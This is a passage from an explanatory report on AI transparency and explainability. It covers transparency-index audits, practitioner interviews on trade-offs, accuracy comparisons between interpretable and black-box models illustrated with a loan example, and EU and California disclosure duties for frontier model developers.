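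Fewer companies also filed their own reports. The seven that did averaged about 54 points, while the six for which the researchers had to search public sources averaged 25. More open companies are probably more willing to file, but the reports also contain information that a search can't find. Mistral filed a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points, perhaps partly because of the missing report.

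Some of the decline appears to be real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI filed a report in both years and still lost 14 points, though the harder questions could explain part of that. It seems likely that transparency fell, but by much less than 17 points.

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The models in the 2025 edition, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, are now well out of date, and their developers may have become more or less open since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats that transparency declined in 2025 and adds that nobody has the standardised data needed to track explainability over time.

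### Public documents and private records

These audits measure disclosure, meaning whether an outsider can find a piece of information, and even that is difficult to establish. Wan and colleagues also had an AI agent search for information on the six companies that filed no report. The agent found relevant material that the human team had missed on an average of 13 questions per company, and the team found material that the agent had missed on an average of eight. Other audits probably also count some hard-to-find information as missing.

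The scorers check whether a company has published something but usually can't check whether it is true. Meta reported that training its model caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions, but nobody could verify this from the model card. Chae and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed for their models and the performance others got when using them.

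These audits also cannot show what companies record privately. If a company publishes no figure for its energy use, outsiders cannot tell whether it kept the figure private or never measured it. When the Index team first asked companies to file reports, in 2024, the companies released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. They may have compiled some of it for the reports, but they probably already had much of it on file.

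A bank has little reason to put its loan model on Hugging Face, so none of these audits would cover it. The bank might have a complete file on why it chose the model's target and its cutoff for refusing loans, or it might have nothing. Researchers can get some idea of what such files contain from interviews, although few interviewers get to read them. The AI Act's documentation duties won't help researchers much, because the file they require is meant for regulators and certifiers.

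## What do developers say transparency costs them?

Most companies answer far fewer of the Foundation Model Transparency Index's questions than IBM does, probably in part because developers expect openness to have drawbacks. Researchers mostly discuss the accuracy a team may lose by choosing a simpler model, but developers also mention several other drawbacks.

For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (online 2024, journal issue 2025), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine German, one Swiss and one Nigerian. Eight of the 14 were data scientists. Most worked for firms that sell AI systems or for the car industry. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, LinkedIn and referrals.

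Clients, end users, managers and regulators asked these practitioners for explanations, often because a law required one or a system had failed to deliver what someone wanted. Data scientists also wanted explanations for their own debugging. Practitioners might use SHAP or LIME for technical and legal colleagues. They had no standard method for end users, so they improvised with plain language, charts, "what if" examples and custom dashboards. The most common complaint, from ten of the 14, was that it was hard to communicate with non-technical people.

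The researchers also asked what practitioners had to trade off against explainability:

| Trade-off | Named by (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Security and privacy | 9 |
| Accuracy | 7 |
| Performance and resources | 6 |
| Data quality | 2 |
| Specific to the application | 2 |

Accuracy gets the most discussion but came second, two people behind security and privacy. Fourteen interviews can't establish a general ranking. Even if the participants were a random sample, the true share who would name security and privacy could be anywhere from 39% to 84%, and for accuracy from 27% to 73%. The categories also affect the order. Security and privacy are two concerns counted as one, while "performance" includes some loss of accuracy from simplifying models, as well as slower systems. The counts show what practitioners worry about, not whether transparency actually reduces accuracy.

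In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) built on this study by asking 20 finance professionals, mostly in Europe, to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. The researchers used the rankings to start conversations and didn't analyse them statistically. Interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions, while cost and speed determined what was feasible. Security, privacy and secrecy weren't on the list, so the study can't show whether they matter most.

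### Explanations that help people cheat

One practitioner in the study by Habiba and colleagues described a system that detects fraudulent car insurance claims. If the insurer explained in detail why a claim looked fraudulent, fraudsters could learn what to avoid next time. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, gave this kind of loss a formal definition:

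$$\text{price of transparency} = \frac{\text{designer's cost when users know the algorithm and adapt to it}}{\text{designer's cost when the algorithm is secret}}$$

A price of 1 means that openness costs the designer nothing.

The best measurement comes from a field experiment in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025). The experiment used an app that recorded how participants used their phones, as some lenders' apps do, and paid them according to what it predicted about them. For example, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week if the app predicted that they had a high income. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports 1,557 participants.

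Some participants knew only what the app was trying to guess. According to the 2026 online appendix, others also saw the formula, which might pay them for each call and deduct money for each text, and a calculator with sliders for trying out different behaviour. Disclosing the formula reduced the performance of standard prediction rules by 23%, with a plausible range of 11% to 35%. The researchers had also measured how easily people could change each behaviour, and built rules that relied less on behaviours that were easy to change. Disclosing these rules reduced performance by only 9.3%.

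The loss would probably be smaller for a bank's refusal letter, because a letter with up to four reasons reveals much less than a formula and a calculator, and debts are harder to change than text messages. But an organised fraud ring stands to gain far more than 1,000 shillings and may try harder.

Some changes in behaviour are also welcome. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) count behaviour as gaming only if it is socially undesirable and wins people results they don't deserve. An applicant who pays off a debt after reading the bank's letter has probably become a safer borrower, while one who hides the debt has gamed the system. Openness may even improve predictions, according to a theoretical model that Cofone and Strandburg cite from *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020). In the model, people can alter both an input that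 causes the outcome and one that merely correlates with it. Björkegren and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which people's effort to change their behaviour reveals something useful about them.

The usual response to the fraud problem is to give different people different amounts of detail. The insurer could tell a customer which statement in the claim it doubts, and show only an auditor the signals that led it to suspect fraud. The practitioner who described the fraud system also accepted that customers might need some explanation, partly for legal reasons.

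### Leaks of personal data and of the model

Outsiders can sometimes work out from a model's answers whether a particular person's record was in its training data. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that detects depression, where learning that someone's record was in the data could reveal their diagnosis. Explanations can increase this risk by giving outsiders more information than the decision alone. The risk is most obvious when the explanation consists of real cases. A bank's loan officer may look at similar past applicants, but showing their records to a new applicant would disclose customers' finances.

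Explanations also partly reveal how a model weighs its inputs, so a competitor who collected enough explanations might be able to build a rough copy of the model. One practitioner worried that disclosing code, algorithms and data would make a system easier to attack. The interviews don't show how often any of this happens.

Protecting privacy also has drawbacks. Bosri and colleagues note that differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person, can reduce the model's performance more for minority groups than for others. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites research on a trade-off between privacy and the quality of counterfactual explanations.

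Here too, the people affected may need less detail than the developers. In *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning*, Chao, Yang and colleagues (2026) mask sensitive inputs and use a language model to turn SHAP values into short stories for non-experts. About three quarters of respondents rated the stories as more comprehensible. This suggests explanations can satisfy readers without technical detail, but the ratings don't measure how much an attacker could infer or whether readers understood the decision correctly.

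### Computing time and delay

LIME and most versions of SHAP run a model thousands of times to explain one output, so the explanation can take much longer than the decision. Whether this delay matters depends on who is waiting for the explanation. One of the finance professionals didn't mind delays during development: "We would press a button in the evening and come in the morning." Another said nobody would use a tool that took an hour to answer. In trading and fraud detection, even a few seconds may be too long.

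None of these studies reports what explanations cost in money, but a rough estimate is possible with some assumptions. The yearly cost is

$$\text{cost} = N \times m \times c$$

where $N$ is the number of decisions explained, $m$ the number of times the model runs per explanation and $c$ the price of one run. Suppose a bank decides a million applications a year and refuses a quarter of them, and 2% of the refused applicants ask for an explanation. Renting a computer costs €0.50 an hour. The computer is as fast as the laptop in the original LIME paper, which ran its forest of decision trees 5,000 times in about three seconds. A SHAP estimate that tries 2,000 groups of inputs against 100 background cases needs 200,000 runs, or two minutes. In the last row, the bank instead uses a large language model that costs €0.001 per run.

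| Method and model | Every decision | Refusals only | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, decision trees | €420 | €100 | €2 |
| SHAP, decision trees | €16,700 | €4,200 | €80 |
| LIME, large language model | €5 million | €1.25 million | €25,000 |

For the decision trees, even the slower method costs less than two cents per decision, so computing costs are a poor reason for this bank not to explain its decisions. The two-minute delay could still be a problem if a customer is waiting. For the language model, each explanation costs €5, which might be more than the rest of the application process. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the rows differ so much that the conclusion would probably still hold. The figures also fit what Evite and colleagues heard in their interviews. One interviewee, whose firm used AI on a small scale, reported no major costs from explanations,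 while another said that finding counterfactuals takes "a very expensive search if it's a big model."

Computing explanations only on request avoids most of the expense, and both Article 86 of the AI Act and Regulation B let a lender wait until a refused applicant asks for the reasons. The lender would have to keep each applicant's data and the exact version of the model used, because otherwise it might explain a decision using a model that didn't make it. A more serious drawback is that many people won't ask, including some who were refused because of an error.

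### Staff time

Checking explanations could easily cost more than computing them. If an employee earning €50 an hour spends ten minutes checking each of the 5,000 explanations that applicants request, the work takes about 830 hours and costs roughly €42,000, which is 500 times the computing cost of the SHAP explanations.

The interviews suggest that much of the effort goes into adapting explanations to their audience. One practitioner interviewed by Habiba and colleagues said that teams often had to build their own tools because they lacked ready-made ones. Deng and colleagues likewise find that responsible-AI tools are seldom tailored to particular applications and workflows. In the finance study, a data scientist showed SHAP charts to a business team that was used to the coefficients of simpler models and didn't understand the charts. The data scientist then had to sort the inputs by hand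 into categories the team could follow, such as those where a higher value raised the score and those where it lowered it. Others used language models to put SHAP values into plain words, but one interviewee warned that the results needed constant manual checks.

Teams can save some of this time by preparing one explanation format per audience instead of a new one for each request. One consultant who certifies AI systems described giving customers a simple reason, such as a low balance, and keeping more technical detail for the developers and auditors who trace the decision. Opaque models can also take up staff time. Evite and colleagues cite earlier research in which financial organisations worried that complex models would lead to long approval processes with their supervisors. I would subtract that time from any estimate of the time explainability takes, but nobody in these studies has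 measured either amount of time.

### Trade secrets and legal exposure

A company may lose its advantage if competitors learn how its scoring model works. Cofone and Strandburg accept that this can discourage innovation, though disclosure can also help others build on an idea. Their main concern is that companies have an incentive to exaggerate the harm from disclosure. A bank that says its model must stay secret may be protecting an invention or hiding a bad model, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Outsiders have the same problem when AI laboratories redact their reports.

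Cofone and Strandburg propose that companies first disclose information that reveals little about a system's design, such as how often it makes each kind of error and how those rates differ between groups. If the differences were large, the company would have to disclose more unless it could show why it shouldn't. The proposal is sensible but would be hard to apply fully to lending, because a bank never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

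Another option is to give access only to auditors bound by confidentiality, who could examine the whole model without revealing it to competitors. This would address most of the trade-secret objection, but a refused applicant would have to trust the auditor and would still need a separate explanation.

Explanations can also create legal risks, which two of the 14 practitioners mentioned as a challenge. If a bank's letter gives debt as the main reason for a refusal but its records show a different reason, the applicant has written evidence against the bank. One finance professional called an inaccurate explanation "a double issue" because it adds to any error the model has already made. But nine of the 14 said that telling users about a product's limits and worst cases could reduce liability. Withholding reasons is also risky where the law requires them. A bank can limit its legal risk by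 keeping the letter short, testing it against the model and storing the full record for auditors. None of the studies estimates how often explanations lead to lawsuits.

### What practitioners and the public say they value

Practitioners bear many of these burdens, while the people their systems judge get much of the benefit, so the two groups might value transparency differently. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, compared them in a survey conducted before the release of ChatGPT. They recruited a US-representative sample of 743 people, 755 online crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners, of whom 516, 607 and 140 respectively passed attention checks.

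Participants chose the five most important of 12 values. The public chose safety most often (76%), and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness and dignity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. When asked about specific systems, practitioners also rated most values as less important than the public did. Their ratings for transparency were 0.09 lower than the public's, against a baseline of 0.77, after adjusting for demographics and the type of system.

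When safety and transparency conflicted, most people in all three groups chose safety. This may not support the practitioners who worry about security, because the survey defined safety as preventing physical, emotional and psychological harm, which is much broader than stopping insurance fraud. The survey had no questions about weighing transparency against accuracy, privacy or cost. Most of the practitioners had responded to an open call on Twitter, so they may not have been typical.

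More recent studies don't fill this gap. Bosri and colleagues surveyed 777 people in the United States in 2025 about conflicts between privacy, fairness, accuracy and security. They found that preferences depended heavily on the situation, but they didn't ask about transparency. For *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2026) asked 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents to talk through a series of dilemmas. Most of them rarely appealed to the values on Jakesch's list, and many reasoned from the law, company policy or business practice. If that is typical, a developer's own opinion of transparency may matter less than whether a client or regulator asks for it.

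## Does an interpretable model predict less well?

Habiba and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners, and half said they had to trade accuracy against explainability. This could mean that a team loses accuracy when it limits itself to models people can follow, or when it adds explanations to the model it already has.

Explaining a finished model does not make it less accurate, as long as the team doesn't change the model. SHAP and LIME send extra cases to the model and record its predictions. If a bank's black-box model gives an applicant a 40% risk of default, it will still give 40% after LIME has queried it 5,000 times. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, notes that many post-hoc methods work with any model and so don't conflict with accuracy, although their explanations may be unreliable.

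Wanting explanations can still reduce accuracy indirectly, by restricting the choice of model. For example, a bank might choose decision trees over a neural network because TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values for trees. The bank loses accuracy if the network would have predicted better.

### The price of interpretability

The price of interpretability is the error of the best interpretable model minus the error of the best model of any kind:

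$$\text{price} = \min_{h \in H_I} R(h) - \min_{h \in H} R(h)$$

$H$ is the set of models the team could use, $H_I$ is the subset that is interpretable, and $R(h)$ is the error that model $h$ makes on new cases. The lowest $R(h)$ in $H_I$ can't be below the lowest in $H$, because every interpretable model also belongs to $H$. The two are equal if one of the best models in $H$ is interpretable.

The price also depends on which errors matter. In the toy loan model, no sum of a debt curve and a payment curve can reproduce all four risks. This is the closest one:

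| Applicant | True risk | Closest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt, no missed payment | 4% | −2% |
| High debt, no missed payment | 8% | 14% |
| Low debt, missed payment | 12% | 18% |
| High debt, missed payment | 40% | 34% |

Every prediction is wrong by six percentage points, and one is impossible. But a bank that refuses anyone above 20% would refuse the same applicants using either column, so the errors don't affect refusals. If the bank also used the predictions to set interest rates, the errors would matter, because people with high debt and a clean record would pay too much.

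In practice a team never has the best possible model, only the one its software learned from limited data. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, therefore split a model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the lowest error that any model of the permitted kind could reach. Estimation error is what gets added because the software had to choose a model from a limited sample. Restricting the choice to interpretable models can only raise the first part or leave it unchanged, but it often lowers the second, because a simple model has fewer ways to fit accidents in the data. With invented numbers:

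| | Interpretable models only | Any model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible error | 16% | 15% |
| Added when learning from 500 loans | 1.5 points | 4 points |
| Total | 17.5% | 19% |
| Added when learning from 500,000 loans | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Total | 16.1% | 15.2% |

The team gains 1.5 points of accuracy by requiring an interpretable model when it has 500 past loans, but loses 0.9 points when it has 500,000.

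Computational limits can also create an accuracy gap. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a type of short logical rule that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no program can reliably find in a reasonable time, though a program can find a much longer rule that predicts equally well. A team might therefore measure a loss of accuracy even when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, because its software couldn't find that model.

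### Many good models, perhaps a simple one

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her argument is that the data for many problems don't single out one best model. Instead, a great many models calculate in different ways and reach almost the same accuracy. If that set is large, it may well include a model that people can follow. Researchers call it the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event. Fazelpour defines it as all models whose error exceeds the lowest by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$:

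$$\{h \in H : R(h) \le R(h^*) + \epsilon\}$$

where $h^*$ is the most accurate model. If any member of this set is interpretable, the price is at most $\epsilon$. The earlier example of one debt recorded in two columns had a tiny set of this kind, with three formulas that gave every real applicant the same score.

Rudin supports the argument with her own projects. In one, a team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records that included cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Performance improved much more when the team interpreted the results, corrected the data and trained again. The most accurate models it found used only a few meaningful inputs.

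Her other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess whether a defendant will be rearrested. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, but three rules did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

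Using fewer inputs can also prevent errors that an accuracy test on clean data would miss. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three.

Matching COMPAS is a fairly weak test, since experts designed it by hand and a machine-learning model might have done better. In response, Rudin cites studies in which interpretable models predicted rearrest about as well as standard machine learning. A harder problem is that a large set of accurate models need not contain a simple one. If loan default depended on combinations of six inputs, there could be millions of accurate models, all of them using those combinations and none of them simple. Fazelpour concludes more cautiously that nobody should assume in advance that interpretability reduces accuracy. Rudin also limits her claim mostly to structured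 data with meaningful inputs, such as age or income, so developers have to measure any loss of accuracy.

### Sixteen drug-research tasks

In an early study from 2011, Johansson and colleagues compared ensembles, which combine many models, with decision trees and lists of rules on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks. The best ensemble method was the random forest, and the main interpretable method was a rule-learning program called Chipper. The average gap in accuracy was below five percentage points, according to the summary in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025).

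Garouani and colleagues call this a limited penalty. Whether the penalty is limited depends on the task, because a gap close to five percentage points would mean almost 500 extra errors in 10,000 loan decisions. The study also predates the Explainable Boosting Machine, a generalized additive model that Microsoft released in 2019, so the gap on the same tasks may be smaller today.

### Students and houses

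In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues measured both accuracy and how well people understood the models. They used records of 1,044 Portuguese students to predict who would fail, and 21,613 house sales near Seattle to predict which homes would sell for at least $645,000. They assumed that the authorities could tutor only a quarter of the students and inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they also measured precision in the top quarter, the share of the model's highest-ranked 25% that did fail or did sell for at least that price.

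| | Best black box | Best interpretable model | Always guessing the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, accuracy | 89% | 88% | 77% |
| Students, precision in top quarter | 77% | 77% | 20% |
| Houses, accuracy | 89% | 88% | 75% |
| Houses, precision in top quarter | 85% | 78% | 20% |

The gap in accuracy was small for both datasets (Bell and colleagues put it below one point before rounding). But a team that compared only overall accuracy would have missed a larger gap in the housing data. There, the black box was seven points better on the measure that mattered most, the share of inspected homes that were the right ones to visit. If the tax office inspected a quarter of the homes in the data, about 5,400, it would visit roughly 380 more of the wrong ones with the interpretable model.

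Two groups of 168 people, one from school education and the other from the property business, then took a survey. Each person saw one black box and one interpretable model. They had to predict each model's answer for a student or house, and then name the input that mattered most to the model overall. On average, people did about equally well with the two kinds of model and rated the interpretable ones as more confusing. With decision trees, they often picked the input at the top of the diagram even when another one mattered more.

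This weakens the case for giving up any accuracy for an interpretable model, since such a model is of little use if people don't understand it better. But the test favored the black boxes quite a bit. Everyone saw a ranking of the model's most important inputs, which came close to giving away the answer to the second task, and some people misread that task as being about the single case in front of them. The participants also only had to predict and describe the models, which is different from looking for faults in them. In the census experiment by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists read the charts of a generalized additive model more accurately than those of SHAP.

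### Recent tests on tables of data

The most thorough recent comparison is *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), by Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues. They trained ten kinds of model on an American health survey of 442,067 people to recognise who had had a heart attack. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who hasn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

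| Model | All 39 inputs | Without two leaking inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.891 | 0.841 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.893 | 0.843 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.893 | 0.843 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.893 | 0.844 |

The two leaking inputs were an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, both of which often come after a heart attack or along with one. They added about 0.05 to every model's score. The best black box beat the Explainable Boosting Machine by only 0.001, so the choice of inputs affected the score about fifty times as much as the choice between these two models. The Explainable Boosting Machine also made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

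With a single cut-off for both sexes, the Explainable Boosting Machine and XGBoost both detected heart attacks less often in women than in men, by about 13 percentage points. The researchers reduced the Explainable Boosting Machine's gap to one point by editing its curves and adjusting the score for each sex. The advantage of these edits is that anyone can read them, but separate cut-offs for men and women worked just as well, including for XGBoost.

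One survey isn't enough to answer the general question, and this one was probably an easy case for interpretable models. Even logistic regression, which relies on a weighted sum of the inputs, came within 0.004 of the best model, which suggests that combinations of inputs hardly mattered. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes, as theory would predict, that generalized additive models compete well on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but fall behind when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs.

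The loss in predictive performance varies much more in *XNNTab* (2025), which compared models on seven datasets using a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The better of a decision tree and a logistic regression scored 0.015 below the best black box on one dataset and 0.19 below it on another. The paper's own neural network, which it classes as fully interpretable, cut the largest gap to about 0.06 and matched the best black box on one dataset. It is less certain that a bank's auditor could follow that network than that they could follow a short decision tree.

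The most accurate models, interpretable or not, have also improved. Tabular foundation models such as TabICL are neural networks that learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new one without further training. According to *TabTune* (2025), which presents software for using them, they typically beat boosted trees by two to four points of accuracy. An interpretable model that matches boosted trees would then be two to four points less accurate than the best model available, whereas a few years ago it would have equaled it. The heart-attack study found no such lead, although it tested early tabular foundation models. Researchers are also trying to make the new models easier to understand. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes one called GAMformer, which produces the curves of a generalized additive model in a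 single step.

A bank with ordinary loan data would probably lose around one point or less of predictive performance by using an interpretable model, but the benchmarks contain enough exceptions that the bank should check.

### Images and language

Rudin's argument is much weaker for images and text, because their raw inputs have no meaning of their own. Nobody can interpret a curve for the brightness of one pixel the way a loan officer can interpret a curve for income, since the pixel's effect depends on thousands of other pixels. Words are a little easier to interpret, although "not" can reverse the effect of whatever follows it. Enouen and Liu describe the accuracy gap between additive models and black boxes as "extremely large" for images and language, and demonstrate it on a bird-recognition task.

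Rudin thinks that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but the result may not be very interpretable. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested two models that recognise 200 species of birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples. One has 2,000 examples and uses ten to explain each prediction. The other is a tree with 511 decision points, which overwhelmed people in a trial run. The researchers therefore showed participants the model's earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two. People's judgments of which image parts looked alike also often differed from the models'.

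In a study of four explanation methods with nearly 1,000 participants, people found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to use the explanations to pick the correct prediction out of four, they succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate before they would switch to it, even though the explanations did little to help them spot errors.

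For most image and language tasks, no known model is both easy to follow and about as accurate as the best black box. Some simple tasks are exceptions. A bank could probably sort customers' letters by topic with a weighted list of words, but it could not summarize the letters that way.

### One point of accuracy in 10,000 loans

Suppose the bank's interpretable model is one percentage point less accurate than its black box. In 10,000 decisions, that means 100 extra errors. In the earlier example, the bank loses €1,000 when it refuses someone who would have repaid and €4,000 when it lends to someone who defaults. The extra errors therefore cost between €100,000 and €400,000.

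Suppose both models learned that a code from the collections department adds 30 percentage points to an applicant's risk. In the old loan files, the code marked people who were already in arrears. The department has since begun giving it to anyone who phones with a question, so the code no longer predicts anything. Accuracy tests on the old files won't reveal the problem. The code appears on 2% of new applications, or 200 of the 10,000.

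With the extra 30 points, all 200 applicants exceed the 20% limit. The bank would have refused 50 of them anyway. Of the other 150, 92% would have repaid, so the fault causes 138 wrong refusals and also prevents 12 bad loans.

| | Extra errors | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model, with the fault removed | 100 | €100,000 to €400,000 |
| Black box, with the fault undetected | 126 | €90,000 |

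The interpretable model makes fewer errors overall if the developers find the fault in it but would have missed it in the black box. To make up for the interpretable model's 100 extra errors on average, when the fault causes 126, being able to read the model must raise the chance of finding the fault by at least 79 percentage points (100/126). Kaur and colleagues' participants found planted data faults in only a quarter of the cases where they could have. If the code appeared on 5% of applications, the fault would cause 315 extra errors, and a rise of 32 points would be enough.

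The black box costs the bank less in the first case, even if nobody ever finds the fault. But this doesn't count what the 138 people lose when the bank wrongly turns them down. The bank might also find the fault with SHAP, or by deleting the code from some files and rerunning the model.

The example also assumes that the model's output alone determines the decision. If a loan officer makes the final decision, a less accurate but interpretable model could lead to better decisions, because the officer can see what the model leaves out and allow for it. COMPAS, for instance, doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

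### Why developers may still expect a loss

Some developers are right that an interpretable model predicts less well on their own data. On the house-price task, a developer who cared about the top quarter would have seen a loss of seven points. Others may have picked up the idea from their field. According to INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023), technology leaders have long assumed that the easier an algorithm is to understand, the less accurate it will be. A well-known chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units.

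Developers who have spent years working with images or text will have seen black-box models predict much better than interpretable ones, and may expect the same gap with a table of loan data.

Unequal effort can also produce a gap. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods for tabular data with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, rated 1450 after tuning and 1532 when the testers also combined several tuned versions. On the usual Elo scale, the combined version would beat the single tuned one on about 62% of datasets, although both use LightGBM. A developer who spends a week tuning boosted trees and then tries a decision tree with its default settings is partly measuring the difference in tuning.

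A developer whose first interpretable model predicts badly may need to try several more. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. When predicting quantities, Explainable Boosting Machines and a method that searches for short formulas were usually the most accurate. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, the ranking varied by dataset, and the researchers couldn't tell from the properties of the data which method would do best. Trying several methods can be slow, because those that search for very compact models take considerably longer to train. In 2018, Rudin complained that standard toolkits offered little support for interpretable models. Billa and colleagues could choose methods with well-maintained public software, so support has improved.

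Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A bank could do this voluntarily, but it would need enough test cases. Suppose it tests a black box and an interpretable model on 1,000 past loans and they disagree about 60, with the black box right on 35 and the interpretable model right on 25. The black box is one percentage point more accurate on these loans, but two equally accurate models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 loans and the same proportions, equally accurate models would almost never differ by that much.

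## How do developers of large language models meet these requirements?

A bank that wants to summarise applicants' letters can't follow Rudin's recommendation to compare a black box with an interpretable model, because no interpretable model can write the summaries. It needs a large language model, whose output is harder to explain than a loan score.

The loan model had a short list of inputs that SHAP could rank, whereas a language model's inputs are words. If a letter has 600 words and its summary has 100, scoring the effect of every word in the letter on every word in the summary produces 60,000 numbers. A developer could add up the scores for each paragraph, but the totals wouldn't show what information the model used from each one.

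The output is also open-ended. Suppose the summary leaves out the applicant's complaint about a wrongly recorded missed payment, and a loan officer wants to know why. Feature attribution explains words the model produced, so it does little to explain an omission. A developer can reword the complaint and run the model again, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the complaint might have appeared even without the rewording. If three of 20 summaries omit it, the true omission rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%. The team is then measuring how often a fault occurs instead of explaining one output, and that measurement is probably more useful to the bank.

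Most teams that build on a language model didn't train it. A bank's developers, for example, write the model's instructions, decide which documents it sees and test the results, and they can record their reasons for each of these choices. They don't know what was in the training data, and if they use the model over the internet, they can't examine its internal calculations either. They depend on documents from the few companies that train such models.

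### What the EU and California require

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. These have applied since August 2025, and the postponement of the high-risk rules didn't affect them. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, though providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

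Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation that includes the key design choices and the reasons for them. It must also inform the developers who build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models have further duties under Article 55, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Wan and colleagues report that companies that signed it score slightly higher on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, mostly because they publish more about matters such as usage policies.

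California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report whenever they release a new model.

| Document | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
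| EU information on capabilities and limits | Developers who build on the model |
| EU summary of training data | Everyone |
| EU report on systemic risks, under the code | The AI Office |
| California framework and transparency reports | Everyone, with redactions |
| California incident reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

A company can use much the same documents to comply with both laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework in California and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU code. It covers severe risks from cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. One example is a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

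OpenAI writes a report on each model the framework covers, and decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It can skip an update if, for example, the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month. It must publish material changes to the framework within 30 days and give its reasons.

Nearly all of these duties concern transparency. None requires anyone to explain a particular output, so the bank is entitled to information about the model's limits but not to an explanation of why the complaint is missing. If the bank instead used a language model to score applicants, the high-risk rules would also apply to that system.

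### Asking the model for an explanation

The easiest way to get a reason is to ask the model why it left out the complaint. It will almost certainly answer fluently, but the answer may be wrong. Someone then has to judge these explanations, possibly thousands of them.

For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI practitioners and researchers about how they meet these requirements. Five were research scientists at large technology companies, two were professors and two were PhD students. Three of the nine hadn't judged explanations directly and drew on similar work, such as evaluating translations.

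All nine said that automated judges, often other language models, were becoming a popular way to score explanations. The five in industry almost always defaulted to them because they needed quick results and rarely had time for human ratings. Academics were more willing to collect human ratings. One professor described having people rate a small part of the data and comparing their ratings with the automated scores.

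The interviewees did not share a definition of a good explanation, though five considered factual accuracy a useful measure. They also found the scores hard to interpret. One wanted the system to explain how it had arrived at a score, but someone would then have to check that explanation too. Another said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it." Trusting a score for that reason has the same weakness as checking SHAP against expert opinion.

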